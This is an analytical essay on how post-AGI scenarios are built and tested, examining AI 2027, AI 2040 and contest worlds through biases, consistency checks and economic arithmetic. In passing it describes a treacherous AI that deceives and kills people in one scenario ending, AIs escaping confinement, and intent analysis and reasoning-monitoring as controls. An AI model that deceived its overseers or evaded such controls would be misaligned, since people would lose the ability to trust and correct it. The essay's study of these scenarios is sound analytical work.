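Authors are tempted to keep today's institutions because survival is often the best guess for each one. Suppose ten institutions each have a 70 per cent chance of surviving until 2045. If their chances are independent, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that all ten survive. The most likely number to disappear is three, but the author doesn't know which three and so keeps all ten.

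Treating AI as a person or a tool is closest to what Ward's students did. Djorgovski argues that imagined aliens mostly reflect our own minds and cultures, and calls AI effectively an alien intelligence that we have made on this planet. A system that can run as ten thousand copies, or go back to an earlier version of itself, isn't much like a colleague or a household appliance. Sometimes the label is deliberate, though. *AI Pathways* presents AI as a tool with the aim that people keep it one.

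Imagining that society stops changing at a scenario's end date is the social version of the end of history illusion. The format of an exercise can encourage this, since a timeline that stops in 2045 gives entrants no reason to think about 2046. Organisers could easily fix this by asking what people in the story expect their lives to be like ten years later, and what they are afraid of.

### Strange for no reason

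Writers who know about this bias may overcorrect. They might give the people of 2045 nine genders, a government of whales and a language of smells, without explaining how any of it came about. Such a world is no more likely than a familiar one, and it is harder to learn from because nothing in it follows from anything else. The French cards have some of this problem too. One shows a whale towing a bus full of passengers along the sea floor, which differs from life in 1900 but doesn't follow from any change then under way in technology or society.

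A strange detail is more useful when it has a cause, because readers can't use it to think about anything else if the author can't say what produced it. The office creatures in *AI 2027*, for example, result from how developers in the story trained the AI.

Familiar features can also be right, because people may keep some institutions they like. Bellamy kept marriage and family dinners, and both were still common in 2000. An author who keeps a family dinner after AGI could defend it by saying who wants it and what would stop them from having it, but not by saying that nobody thought of changing it.

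Stories also need some familiar things, because a reader who can't tell what anyone in a story wants will probably stop reading. Literary Hub's *But Where’s Its Anus?*, an essay on imaginary aliens, describes a conflict between inventing truly alien life and inventing aliens that serve a purpose for the characters or readers.

There is some evidence that people remember slightly odd ideas best. Nautilus' *Finding the Perfect Amount of Creativity* argues that the most compelling inventions depart only a little from what we expect, which makes Ward's horned people and winged horses look less like failures. Staying close to the familiar helps an author attract readers, but readers pass on the worlds that are easy to remember, so the best-known worlds may be more familiar than the real future will be.

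### Remedies and the evidence for them

An author can begin by listing everything in a world that is the same as today, with a reason for each item. For the French town, the list might include the town hall, the public meeting, money, and France. This takes little effort, but there isn't much evidence that it makes people expect more change. In survey experiments on political attitudes, there were only limited signs that reminding people of past changes in their views made them expect more change in future. Bellamy's example is also a reason for caution, because he had plainly thought about women's dependence on their husbands and abolished it, but still gave women the lighter work.

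The next step is to reverse one item at a time and follow the consequences. If the computing dividend went to the town instead of to each resident, Inès might lose her income by moving away, and her neighbours would have a reason to keep newcomers out. The meeting at the town hall might then be about who counts as a resident. Reversing one item at a time lets the author see what caused what. But the list still comes from the present, so nobody can reverse an assumption they haven't noticed. No experiment seems to have tested this method on scenarios. The students' attempts to make their aliens wildly different suggest that a general request for originality isn't enough, which is some reason to try a more specific one.

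Starting from constraints has better support. An author first asks what any society with AGI would have to deal with, such as energy supply or land ownership, and then asks what institutions might handle it. In the drawing experiments, most people started from a particular animal, but a minority started from more abstract ideas, such as what makes something an animal, and drew more original creatures. These people chose their own approach, so some of the difference may be because they were already more inventive. Hanson's 15-kilometre limit on meetings between fast ems came from reasoning about constraints, and few people would have thought of it by altering a present-day city.

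Mixing authors should help where people's assumptions differ, though Pérez-Ortiz, who recommends it, doesn't test it. The Psychologist describes research by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura, who compared the past change that about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans reported with the future change they expected. The two groups differed in how strongly they showed the end of history illusion. However, drawings from several countries share the same basic features, so a mixed team would probably still give its aliens eyes. The public workshops suggest a similar limit, since they brought in new concerns more reliably than new kinds of society.

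Language models can produce fifty variants of a world in a few minutes, which no workshop can. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which forecasters became 23 per cent more accurate when they used a model as an assistant, without their forecasts becoming less diverse. But forecasters choose a probability for an event that somebody has already described, while worldbuilders have to think of the event. In Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's experiment on short fiction, published in 2024, readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but the stories were also more alike. A model might therefore improve one team's world, but a contest in which every team used the same model could end up with less variety.

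The order of work may also matter. Older children and adults draw more original animals after seeing fewer examples, and engineers designing a spill-proof cup have copied features of an example even when told not to. Reading a model's fifty variants means seeing fifty examples, so authors should probably write their own version first.

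## Testing a scenario's plausibility and consistency

An author who has made a world less familiar still has to check whether it could exist. A scenario is plausible if it could happen given what we know, and internally consistent if all its parts can be true at once. A scenario can be both and still be improbable. Twenty heads in a row is a plausible and consistent result for a fair coin, but its probability is about one in a million. People find this difference harder to see in stories, because a detail that makes a story less likely often makes it easier to believe.

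### Why detail persuades

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that America and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent for the first group. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 and called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

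They attributed this to the invasion supplying a cause. People can easily judge that a break in relations would be likely if Russia invaded Poland, and that raises their estimate of both events happening. Students made the same mistake when they judged a deadly flood somewhere in North America to be more likely if the question mentioned a Californian earthquake that caused it.

The forecasters have a partial defence. Each group saw only one version of the question, so the second group learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the first may not have considered, and part of the error may have been the first group's lack of imagination. But this does not help someone reading a scenario, who sees only the route the author wrote down.

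If a story needs ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. If the first step makes the rest much easier, so that the other nine are each 95 per cent likely, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. Readers tend to overestimate the chance of a story with many steps and underestimate the chance that a plan with many ways to fail will do so. A plan with ten independent ways to fail, each 5 per cent likely, has about a 40 per cent chance of failing, but no single failure is likely enough to make a convincing story.

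Counting cases can help people avoid judging two things together to be more common than one of them alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a health survey, 65 per cent said that more men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at any age. Only 25 per cent made this mistake when the question was about 100 particular men, and 11 per cent when they also had to say how many of the men were over 55. A reader of *AI 2040* could likewise imagine 100 worlds that reach 2029 with AI much like today's, and write down how many get a treaty and in how many of those it lasts.

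### When the odds add up to more than 100

Writing several scenarios keeps people from considering only one future, but it can also lead them to overestimate how likely those futures are. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts worked through different futures for countries such as Canada. Imagining each future in detail made it seem more likely, and the experts did not lower their probabilities for the others enough to compensate, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were more prone to this error than the stubborn ones.

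Suppose a group thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that most French people will live on wages in 2045, a 30 per cent chance that they will live on a public dividend, and a 10 per cent chance that they will live on their own capital. After a morning of stories about all three, the group's estimates are 60, 45 and 35 per cent, which add up to 140. Dividing each by 1.4 brings the total back to 100, but the estimate for capital has risen from 10 to 25 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about France. The group would do better to write down its probabilities before the stories begin and change them afterwards only if somebody can give a reason.

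### Scenarios that stand for many futures

Authors often respond to the objection that a detailed scenario is improbable by saying that it represents a family of similar futures. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, admitted that his first reaction to *AI 2040* was that too many unlikely things had to go right. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and replies that whatever happens will also involve unlikely events, and that anyone telling a story has to choose one path out of many.

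A scenario's conclusion can hold even if the exact story doesn't happen, depending on how many of the details the conclusion needs. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. A good outcome that needs all ten has an 11 per cent chance, while one that needs at least eight has a 68 per cent chance. Scenario writers therefore have to say which details could change without changing the ending.

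Some details of *AI 2040* could change without undermining the scenario. Kyle Corbitt, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres there in 2030. If he is right, the data centres could presumably go somewhere else. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, says the plan is reasonably robust to being carried out only partly or less well. But every version needs America and China to agree and to be able to check on each other, so a reader who thinks that impossible should reject them all.

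The reply also fails if there is no limit on which futures belong to the family. If an author counts any future with a treaty as a success for the scenario, and any future without one as part of a different family, no outcome could refute the claim.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

The morphological box discards pairs of values that can't coexist. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart introduced in 2006, checks whether the parts of a world would keep one another in place. It has four steps:

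1. List the factors and the possible states of each.
2. Score how strongly each state favours or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3.
3. Choose one state for each factor. Then, for every factor, add up the scores that its possible states receive from the states chosen for the other factors.
4. Keep the combination only if each chosen state scores at least as high as its rivals.

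In symbols, if s<sub>i</sub> is the state chosen for factor i, the score of state k of factor j is

B<sub>j</sub>(k) = Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, k)

where C<sub>ij</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, k) is the number the analyst gave to the influence of s<sub>i</sub> on k. The combination survives if B<sub>j</sub>(s<sub>j</sub>) ≥ B<sub>j</sub>(k) for every factor j and every state k.

This illustration uses invented scores for three factors in a world after AGI. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns.

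| | Few firms own the best AI | Many owners | Public dividend | No dividend | Treaty | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few firms** | | | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Many owners** | | | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Public dividend** | +1 | −1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| **No dividend** | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Treaty** | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | | |
| **Rivalry** | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | | |

Every score needs a reason. In this example, a treaty makes widespread ownership more likely because the countries that sign it have to share their research. It also makes a dividend more likely because it frees money that would have gone on weapons. A dividend makes ownership by a few big firms slightly more likely, since voters who live off the firms' profits will protect them.

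Take a world in which a few firms own the best AI, everybody receives a dividend, and a treaty keeps the peace. It sounds reasonable, but the scores show a weak point:

| Factor | Chosen state | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Few firms: +1 − 2 = −1 | Many owners: −1 + 2 = +1 |
| Income | Dividend: +1 + 2 = +3 | No dividend: −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Great powers | Treaty: −1 + 2 = +1 | Rivalry: +1 − 2 = −1 |

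The treaty undermines the few firms more than the dividend protects them, so ownership would tend to spread. If the analyst changes that factor to many owners and recalculates, all three chosen states score higher than their alternatives, and the world passes the consistency test. Only one other of the eight possible combinations passes, the one in which a few firms own the best AI, nobody gets a dividend, and the great powers are rivals.

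The second surviving scenario combines a few firms with no dividend, although each counts against the other. An analyst checking pairs might have rejected that combination, but it survives here because rivalry supports both. Accounting for such effects is the main advantage over the morphological box, which has no way to let a third factor offset the tension within a pair.

This method requires much more judgement. Five factors with three states each need 180 scores, twice the number of pairs in the box, because influence can run in either direction. A single score can also change the results. If the treaty were scored as having no effect on who owns the AI, the peaceful world with a few firms would survive and the one with many owners would fail. Analysts who disagree about a score can rerun the sums with both numbers to see whether the results change.

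A world that passes the test would be stable if it came about, but there may be no way to reach it from the present. Worlds that pass may also differ in how likely they are. A world that fails could still last for decades while its parts slowly change, which may be long enough for the people living in it to think of it as normal.

### Checking the sums in AI 2040

A scenario's numbers are easier to test than its politics because readers can work out what else would have to be true. *AI 2040* is a good subject because it contains so many numbers. When the AI Futures Project announced it and invited comments, one reader quoted a footnote in which world output grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. Two hundred orders of magnitude would be a factor of one followed by 200 zeros. The intended figure was evidently 200-fold, which means average growth of about 70 per cent a year and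 fits under the plan's limit of one doubling a year.

The citizen's dividend is a bigger problem. In *Introducing Plan A*, it rises 64-fold in the two years to 2035, reaching $1.6 million, which means it doubles every four months. An economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in two years, so the dividend's share of the economy would have to grow 16-fold.

The dividend is pegged to computing power, so if each unit of computing keeps its value, the supply must also double every four months, and manufacturers must make enough chips to support that growth. If the supply grows more slowly, each unit must become much more valuable, although people normally pay less for something as it becomes plentiful. The plan might also start by paying out a small part of the revenue and then raise that part. Any of these could work in a story, but they describe different economies.

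Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives other figures for the same scenario: $45,000 in 2032, $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. With these figures, the dividend doubles about every eight months up to 2035 and every 18 months after that. This fits the rest of the scenario better. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's population of expert-level AIs doubles once or twice a year, so a dividend that doubled every four months would grow faster than the AIs that fund it.

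Even at the lower figure of $1 million each, paying the dividend to America's roughly 270 million adults would cost $270 trillion, around nine times what the country now produces in a year. If the economy started doubling every year in 2032, output in 2035 would be 16 times today's, and the dividend would take more than half of it. At $1.6 million each, it would take nearly nine-tenths, leaving very little to build the next year's factories. This comparison is rough because the scenario's dollars allow for collapsing prices. But it shows that the fees on computing and robots that fund the dividend must amount to most of the economy, which is a far bigger claim than that the payments would be generous.

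*Introducing Plan A* also correctly calculates that America's economy would be nine times the size of China's after ten years, but this assumes that America grows by 150 per cent a year, which would bring its economy to about 9,500 times its starting size. The ninefold gap therefore applies to the uncontrolled race that the plan is meant to prevent, and can't be combined with the plan's own 200-fold growth. In that race, America's economy would already be about twice the size of China's after three years, so the scenario should consider what China would do at roughly that point.

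### Incentives, stability and resources

A reader can check incentives by asking why each main party would do what the story needs. *AI 2040* relaxes this test for America, which it assumes will make good choices, but applies it to everyone else. It argues that China would accept a deal because it is behind, and a tie that both sides enforce is better than losing.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that treating China simply as a country losing the AI race leaves out its government's other motives. The government regards making its own technology as essential to the regime's survival and to its military plans, and it could use AI to strengthen the Party's power at home. A deal is still possible, but a treaty that opened every Chinese data centre to American inspectors would work against those aims.

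A plausible scenario must also give companies reasons to act as it describes. Séb Krier complains that Plan A forces firms to share their intellectual property and assumes this will barely affect their profits. Someone still has to pay for research after the firms have shared their secrets. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* stresses the benefit to the public, since outside researchers could see the safety evidence that laboratories now keep to themselves.

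A stability check tests whether an arrangement would last as long as the story needs. The American–Chinese deal begins in 2029 and has to last until 2040. With a 5 per cent chance of collapse each year, it would have about a 57 per cent chance of lasting those eleven years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance falls to about 31 per cent. The precedents in *Introducing Plan A* are mixed. The nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia held for a few decades, while the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

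The plan addresses the risk of cheating. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to get dangerously far ahead. An open collapse of the deal might be worse. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that computing power would have kept accumulating during the deal, so a new race would be much faster than the one the deal had interrupted. The plan calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal began, but this would restore the old position only if both governments did so when they trusted each other least.

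A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks the technology is the source of the instability. With millions of expert-level AIs at work, the commenter expects superintelligence within a few years, whatever the treaty says. The authors partly concede the point, warning that better chips and algorithms could eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware. They disagree over whether this takes three years or fifteen, and the plan works only if it is closer to fifteen.

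Resource limits are the least open to argument. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of energy. If that rose 200-fold along with output, it would reach 4,000 terawatts, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. Spread over the earth's surface, that is about 8 watts per square metre, roughly twice the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A world with 200 times today's output would therefore have to get much more out of each unit of energy, rely on sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, or move its industry into space.

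Shortages can also stop growth long before physical limits do. One reader commenting on *AI industrial takeoff part 1* suggests that chip-making might delay the fourth doubling of the economy even if it doesn't delay the first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, including regulation and production bottlenecks. That would mean growth of roughly 30 per cent a year, while *AI 2040* has 85 per cent by 2032–33. Anthropic's paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which output is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Another group of experts, asked to assume rapid progress in AI, forecast growth of around 4 per cent a year.

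Being far outside these estimates doesn't make *AI 2040* impossible. It argues that robots would build more robots, which nobody has tested at the scale it describes. Andy Masley, who reviewed the scenario before publication, said he had no idea whether its assumptions about AI progress were right, but once he granted them, he was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions.

### Grading past scenarios

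When the assumptions are this uncertain, it makes sense to check how well the scenario writers' past predictions have held up. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI, which Mowshowitz finds "remarkably similar" to the real 2026. He also calls *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026. Both men admire *AI 2027*, and Alexander helped write it.

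Grading a scenario properly would start with a list of every checkable claim in it, drawn up without knowing which came true. People who didn't write the scenario would mark each claim, count the misses, and compare the score with that of a simple alternative, such as assuming that every trend of 2021 continued. A vague claim that AI would get better at programming should earn very little credit, since almost everybody expected it.

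Tournaments come closer to this standard because the organisers fix the questions in advance. Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, according to Mowshowitz. This is good evidence of skill at predicting a year ahead, though with so many entries, luck probably helped those near the top.

The dates in *AI 2027* look early, even to its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, an AI that does research better than any person exists by October 2027. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. An error of about a year would be a good result for a forecast of something so new, but the dates are the part of the scenario that most people remember.

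Accurate early predictions are weak evidence about how a scenario ends. Both endings of *AI 2027* share the same history until October 2027, so every correct prediction up to that point supports extinction and prosperity equally. The endings depend on whether an AI's motives are what its makers intended and on how a small committee votes, and correctly predicting the sales of coding agents does not show good judgement about either.

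Some long-range forecasts prove accurate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage even in the short run.

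Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Life after AGI would change quickly, and nobody has specialised in it by watching it happen. Single events could also have changed the study's results, just as they can change a scenario writer's reputation. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown, while a nuclear war would have erased it.

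### Scenarios that were useful without being accurate

A scenario can be wrong about the future and still improve a decision. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his most senior general whether such a thing could happen. The general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Although no teenager had nearly started a war, the film prompted a question that officials could investigate, and the steps from that question to the directive can be dated.

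*AI 2027* has no comparable record of influencing decisions so far. The American vice president read it, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says that it "made waves" in technology and politics. This shows that it reached people, but evidence of influence would be a decision that came out differently because of it, preferably documented in a memo or described by a participant with no stake in the scenario's reputation. One contributor to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that officials were the right readers for the sequel, since so much of it would strike them as too strange.

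Officials have historically underused forecasts, according to Sarma and colleagues, partly because forecasts rarely show what the officials' own choices would change. *AI 2040* tries to show this. The AI Futures Project says it is recommending the plan and predicting the effects of carrying it out. A minister can reject the prediction of 85 per cent growth and still accept the recommendation to inspect data centres, provided the inspections don't depend on the growth. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan, thought readers would struggle to tell which parts were aims and which were included for realism, and Mowshowitz reports that many did.

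Kokotajlo told Semafor that his goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and the best case for detailed scenarios is that they are useful as analysis. The AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny," in which a policy's supporters try to write a detailed, believable story where it succeeds, and learn something if they can't. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that a plan nobody has worked through in this way is more likely to contain unnoticed contradictions.

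Specific details mislead readers about how probable a scenario is, but they also make the scenario possible to test. "Share the gains from AI" is too vague to check. If a scenario specifies $1.6 million in 2035, a reader can do the arithmetic and ask where the money comes from, and the author has to change the number or explain it.

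## What the published worlds share and leave out

Asking the same questions of several worlds shows which answers they share and which subjects they leave out. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of these worlds, so the coding in the table is new, and no second reader has checked it. The sample is small and hand-picked, and a different choice of worlds would change the counts. The coding also relies partly on summaries and interviews with authors, so a world marked "unclear" on a subject may still cover it in the full version.

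| World | Who holds power | How people get income | What they do all day | Do AIs have moral standing? | Do nation-states survive? | What removes the danger | How far past AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Light* | People and an AI that merges with them | Equal shares of all resources | Live in like-minded groups; some build in space | Unclear | Unclear; there is a global alliance | Tests of what AIs intend, then the alliance | At least 5 years |
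| *Core Central* | Governments that rely on one AI system | Unclear; work is becoming optional | Study, hobbies | Its makers gave it none | Yes, but they will soon vote on merging | Research funding and tests of what AIs intend | 5 years |
| *Digital Nations* | States and online nations, some founded by AIs | Unclear; inequality persists | Take part in several communities | Yes, as persons | Yes, but weaker | A loving upbringing for AIs | At least 5 years |
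| *Hall of Mirrors* | Four companies, at least in America | Wages from needless jobs | Office politics, AI therapy | Unclear | Weakly, in America | Confinement and luck | At least 5 years |
| Tool AI | People, using AI as a tool | Work and public dividends | Work with AI tools | Unclear | Yes | Developers avoid building AGI | Stops before AGI, in 2035 |
| d/acc | Local communities and open projects | Varied work | Mixed careers, for scientists | Unclear | Apparently | Defensive technology comes first | No clear AGI; stops in 2035 |
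| *AI 2027*, race | A treacherous AI | Basic income, until 2030 | Entertainment, pretend jobs | Unclear | In name, until 2030 | Nothing | About 8 years |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A small committee | Basic income | Shopping, religion, simpler living | Left open | Under a world government | Quick alignment research, then a deal | About 3 years |
| *AI 2040* | Governments, with AIs holding ultimate powers | Citizen's dividend | Mostly leisure | Unclear | Yes | A treaty, then years of research | About 5 years, plus an epilogue |
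| *The Age of Em* | Ems | Wages for ems, investments for people | Ems work; people live like retirees | Yes, as workers with wages | Unclear | Nothing; people rely on property law | One undated era |
| *A Bright Winter* | Companies and states | Wages | Work with AI tools | Unclear | Yes | AI stops improving much | No AGI; stops in 2029 |

### What keeps turning up

In five of the eleven worlds, everybody receives a payment or a share of wealth whether or not they have a job. In a sixth, *The Age of Em*, people live on private investments instead. Guillaume Riesen, who hosts the Future of Life Institute's podcast about its contest, says a lot of the entries had some form of basic income. *To Light* goes further and resets the distribution of wealth. Yass would also give everybody the best possible financial adviser. He thinks good advice might keep the world fair without further redistribution,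 although he isn't sure. Such an adviser might stop people from selling a galaxy too cheaply, which was the worry about *AI 2040*. But people can ignore advice, and some would still be luckier than others.

A shared income is compatible with almost any distribution of power, as the two endings of *AI 2027* show.

Cures appear in these worlds about as often as dividends. *To Light* and *Core Central* both have treatments that extend life, and *Introducing Plan A* promises a cure for cancer by 2035. Özcan and colleagues describe much more modest progress in *A Bright Winter*, where doctors use AI to help with diagnoses and learn to check its recommendations. Yass is unusual in showing a new political problem that a cure creates, which is what to do about people who refuse it.

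AI also advises governments in many of these worlds. By 2043 every government in *Core Central* has integrated the AI system into its work. Joining is voluntary, but a leader who refused would see living standards rise in neighbouring countries. One team member told the Future of Life Institute that he still wasn't sure how he felt about that disparity. The system also has to decide what to improve, and a measure such as GDP tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. The team hoped to avoid this problem by tracking a great many measures at once.

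*Peace Through Prophecy*, the contest world by Wagner and his team, combines AI research tools with prediction markets, in which people bet on what a policy would achieve. One of its creators spoke to the Future of Life Institute from "a position of doubt", because nobody had tried these institutions at that scale. Another episode in the series features a world built around AI advisers that help people make better decisions. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials also follow excellent advice from an AI that helps to kill them. Voters in all these worlds would need a way to tell honest advisers from treacherous ones.

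The danger from AI often ends after an event that frightens governments without destroying them. In *To Light*, a test reveals that an AI expects humans to die out. *Core Central* has several scares over runaway AIs, and *AI 2040* has what *Introducing Plan A* calls "Mythos moments", after one of Anthropic's models. In *Peace Through Prophecy*, American and Chinese military AIs provoke each other into a brief conflict, and the shock leads to a global agreement on AI safety. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, as summarised by the website AI World, safety concerns lead to cooperation that is hard to enforce.

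BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, hosts a reader's brief notes on three of the contest worlds. Global cooperation appears in the notes on all three, which agrees with the table, though the notes are not a formal study. The reader gave up trying to understand what a Core was and found the exercise less helpful than expected.

For a scare to change policy, it has to be serious enough to prompt a government to act, but not so serious that the government can no longer do so. Scenario writers can choose an incident of that severity, but real governments can't choose which incidents they face.

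Cooperation also needs a technical success to go with it. *Core Central* relies on "intent analysis", which means finding out how an AI plans to reach its goal as well as what the goal is. One of its authors illustrated this with a story by the video maker Tom Scott about an AI that removes unlicensed music from the internet. The AI realises that people also remember the music, and deletes decades of songs from everyone's memory. Its goal sounds harmless, but anybody who saw the plan would stop it. The author admitted that nobody yet knows how to do this analysis, and that an AI might deceive itself about its intentions.

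### Gaps, and some exceptions

Several subjects that seem to be missing do appear, usually in one world or in passing. The clearest case is the interests of AIs. *Digital Nations* and *The Age of Em* treat artificial minds as members of society, and a footnote to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* lists their rights as a question for later. The *Core Central* team said they "never included a value for the AI". In their world, if part of the system developed different aims, the rest would remove it like a tumour. Riesen asked what would happen to a Core that only wanted to make the most beautiful music. One team member suggested it might move to a new role, but wondered how anyone could be sure that a Core that had drifted from education to gardening wouldn't later drift to murder.

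*AI 2040* raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Its governments keep millions or billions of expert-level AIs in guarded data centres for years, read their reasoning and set them to work on alignment. *Introducing Plan A* says people would prepare to trade with any that escaped instead of treating them entirely as enemies. That is a sensible safety precaution, but it doesn't address whether the AIs can suffer. Confining billions of them might be one of the worst things people have ever done if they can, and morally trivial if they can't, so the plan needs an answer before the work starts.

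Animals get less attention. *Digital Nations* describes a world with less factory farming, and in another finalist, AI lets people talk to animals. Yass suggested telling an AI to work out what humans and animals want. But in *To Light*, only humans receive shares of wealth, so an animal's wishes would count only if a person or the AI chose to act on them.

Religion survives in several of these worlds but plays little part in events, and it is harder to find a world in which a church or mosque changes what a government does about AI. Hanson's ems are often religious, and some people in *AI 2027* turn to religion when their jobs disappear. One *Core Central* author complained that simpler science fiction, such as *Star Trek*, makes human conflict vanish, and insisted that people in 2045 would still disagree about religion, politics and nationality.

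The published worlds also rarely mention families and births, though these affect the size of every dividend. If nobody dies and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, it doubles in about 70 years, and equal shares of a fixed stock of resources must halve. If the original owners keep their shares instead, their grandchildren have to inherit or go without. Whether a settlement that looks equal at first stays equal therefore depends on its rule about children.

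The role of poorer countries varies widely between worlds. In *AI 2040*, countries other than America and China join the agreement as observers, with a share of the benefits but hardly a vote. *Introducing Plan A* says that including them isn't strictly necessary, since they couldn't do much with AI, and calls it "a nice gesture". In *Digital Nations*, by a team in Nairobi, African countries open their borders to trade and travel, and Congo ends extreme poverty around 2038. Growth there still lags behind the population, and inequality persists for years. Conrad Whitaker told the Future of Life Institute that the team wanted a less Western view, and that finding events other people would overlook took a lot of effort.

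Conflict between great powers appears in many of these scenarios, but ordinary crime is less common. In two exceptions, attackers use AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019), written for its Augmented Intelligence Summit, describes AI-assisted attacks that have killed people around the world, along with severe environmental damage. In Decentralised Mayhem, the other ending of The Plateau, ransomware hits shops and town councils. Small firms must then buy protection from AI companies, and resent paying an industry they blame for the problem.

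AI in these worlds usually either works or betrays people, and seldom just breaks down. Breakdowns are most visible in the worlds without superintelligence. The d/acc scenario includes plans for power cuts, and the scheduling assistants in *A Bright Winter* need safeguards against booking two meetings at once. Ordinary failures would still matter after AGI. If a French dividend system paid 99.9 per cent of 50 million adults each month, the other 50,000 would go without that income, and many of them would have no wages to fall back on.

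The accounts also stop early. *Core Central* ends five years after AGI. Apart from the epilogue to *AI 2040* and perhaps *The Age of Em*, none of the worlds in the table lasts long enough for a child born after AGI to grow up. Adults who remember working for a living might be grateful for a dividend that their children regard as too small. *Core Central* does include people who want their own local AI systems outside the Cores, but one of its authors called their discontent a problem for later.

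### Why the authors agree

The simplest explanation is that many of the authors know one another. Nine of the eleven worlds come from three organisations: four from the Future of Life Institute's contest, three from the AI Futures Project and two from the Foresight Institute. Aguirre, who presented the Future of Life Institute's contest in a video, was among the people the Foresight Institute consulted on Tool AI, and his colleague Emilia Javorsky advised on d/acc. The Future of Life Institute later had Erkers on its podcast to discuss both worlds. The Centre for Future Generations started from different models, including scenario work by RAND, Shell and the UN's climate panel, but the AI Futures Project commented on its drafts.

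The writers also read some of the same books. Both *Core Central* authors who discussed their influences named Banks's Culture novels. Yass recommends a book by Hanson about hidden motives, and Wagner finds pessimism like Hanson's in *Hall of Mirrors*. Yass noticed that his dove-shaped drones resembled some in *Terra Ignota*, a series of novels by a historian, although he hadn't felt he was borrowing them when he wrote the entry.

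A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n opinions are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is about as informative as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. With eleven worlds and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Even at 0.1, it is only five or six. Nobody has measured the correlation between these authors, and a world isn't a numerical estimate. But the calculation shows how quickly agreement loses value when people share assumptions.

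*Core Central* and *To Light* both depend on reading an AI's intentions, though they differ in tone and technology. Wagner stresses the differences between the finalists in his guide to the contest. He compares *Core Central* to a UN report and recommends *To Light* to readers who want hive minds around the sun and a fungus that improves their health.

The contest's ground rules explain why AGI goes well in the four contest worlds, but they explain the dividends less well. The rules did not cover income, although mass poverty would presumably have counted as dystopian. People also get a basic income in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and no rule required that ending to be pleasant.

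The published worlds probably have many of their gaps because of who they were written for. In *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the Future of Life Institute hoped that answers about arms races and control would suggest policies to campaign for. The Centre for Future Generations wanted policymakers to test their plans against its scenarios. Officials can negotiate treaties, so scenarios written for them describe treaties and leave out personal events such as weddings.

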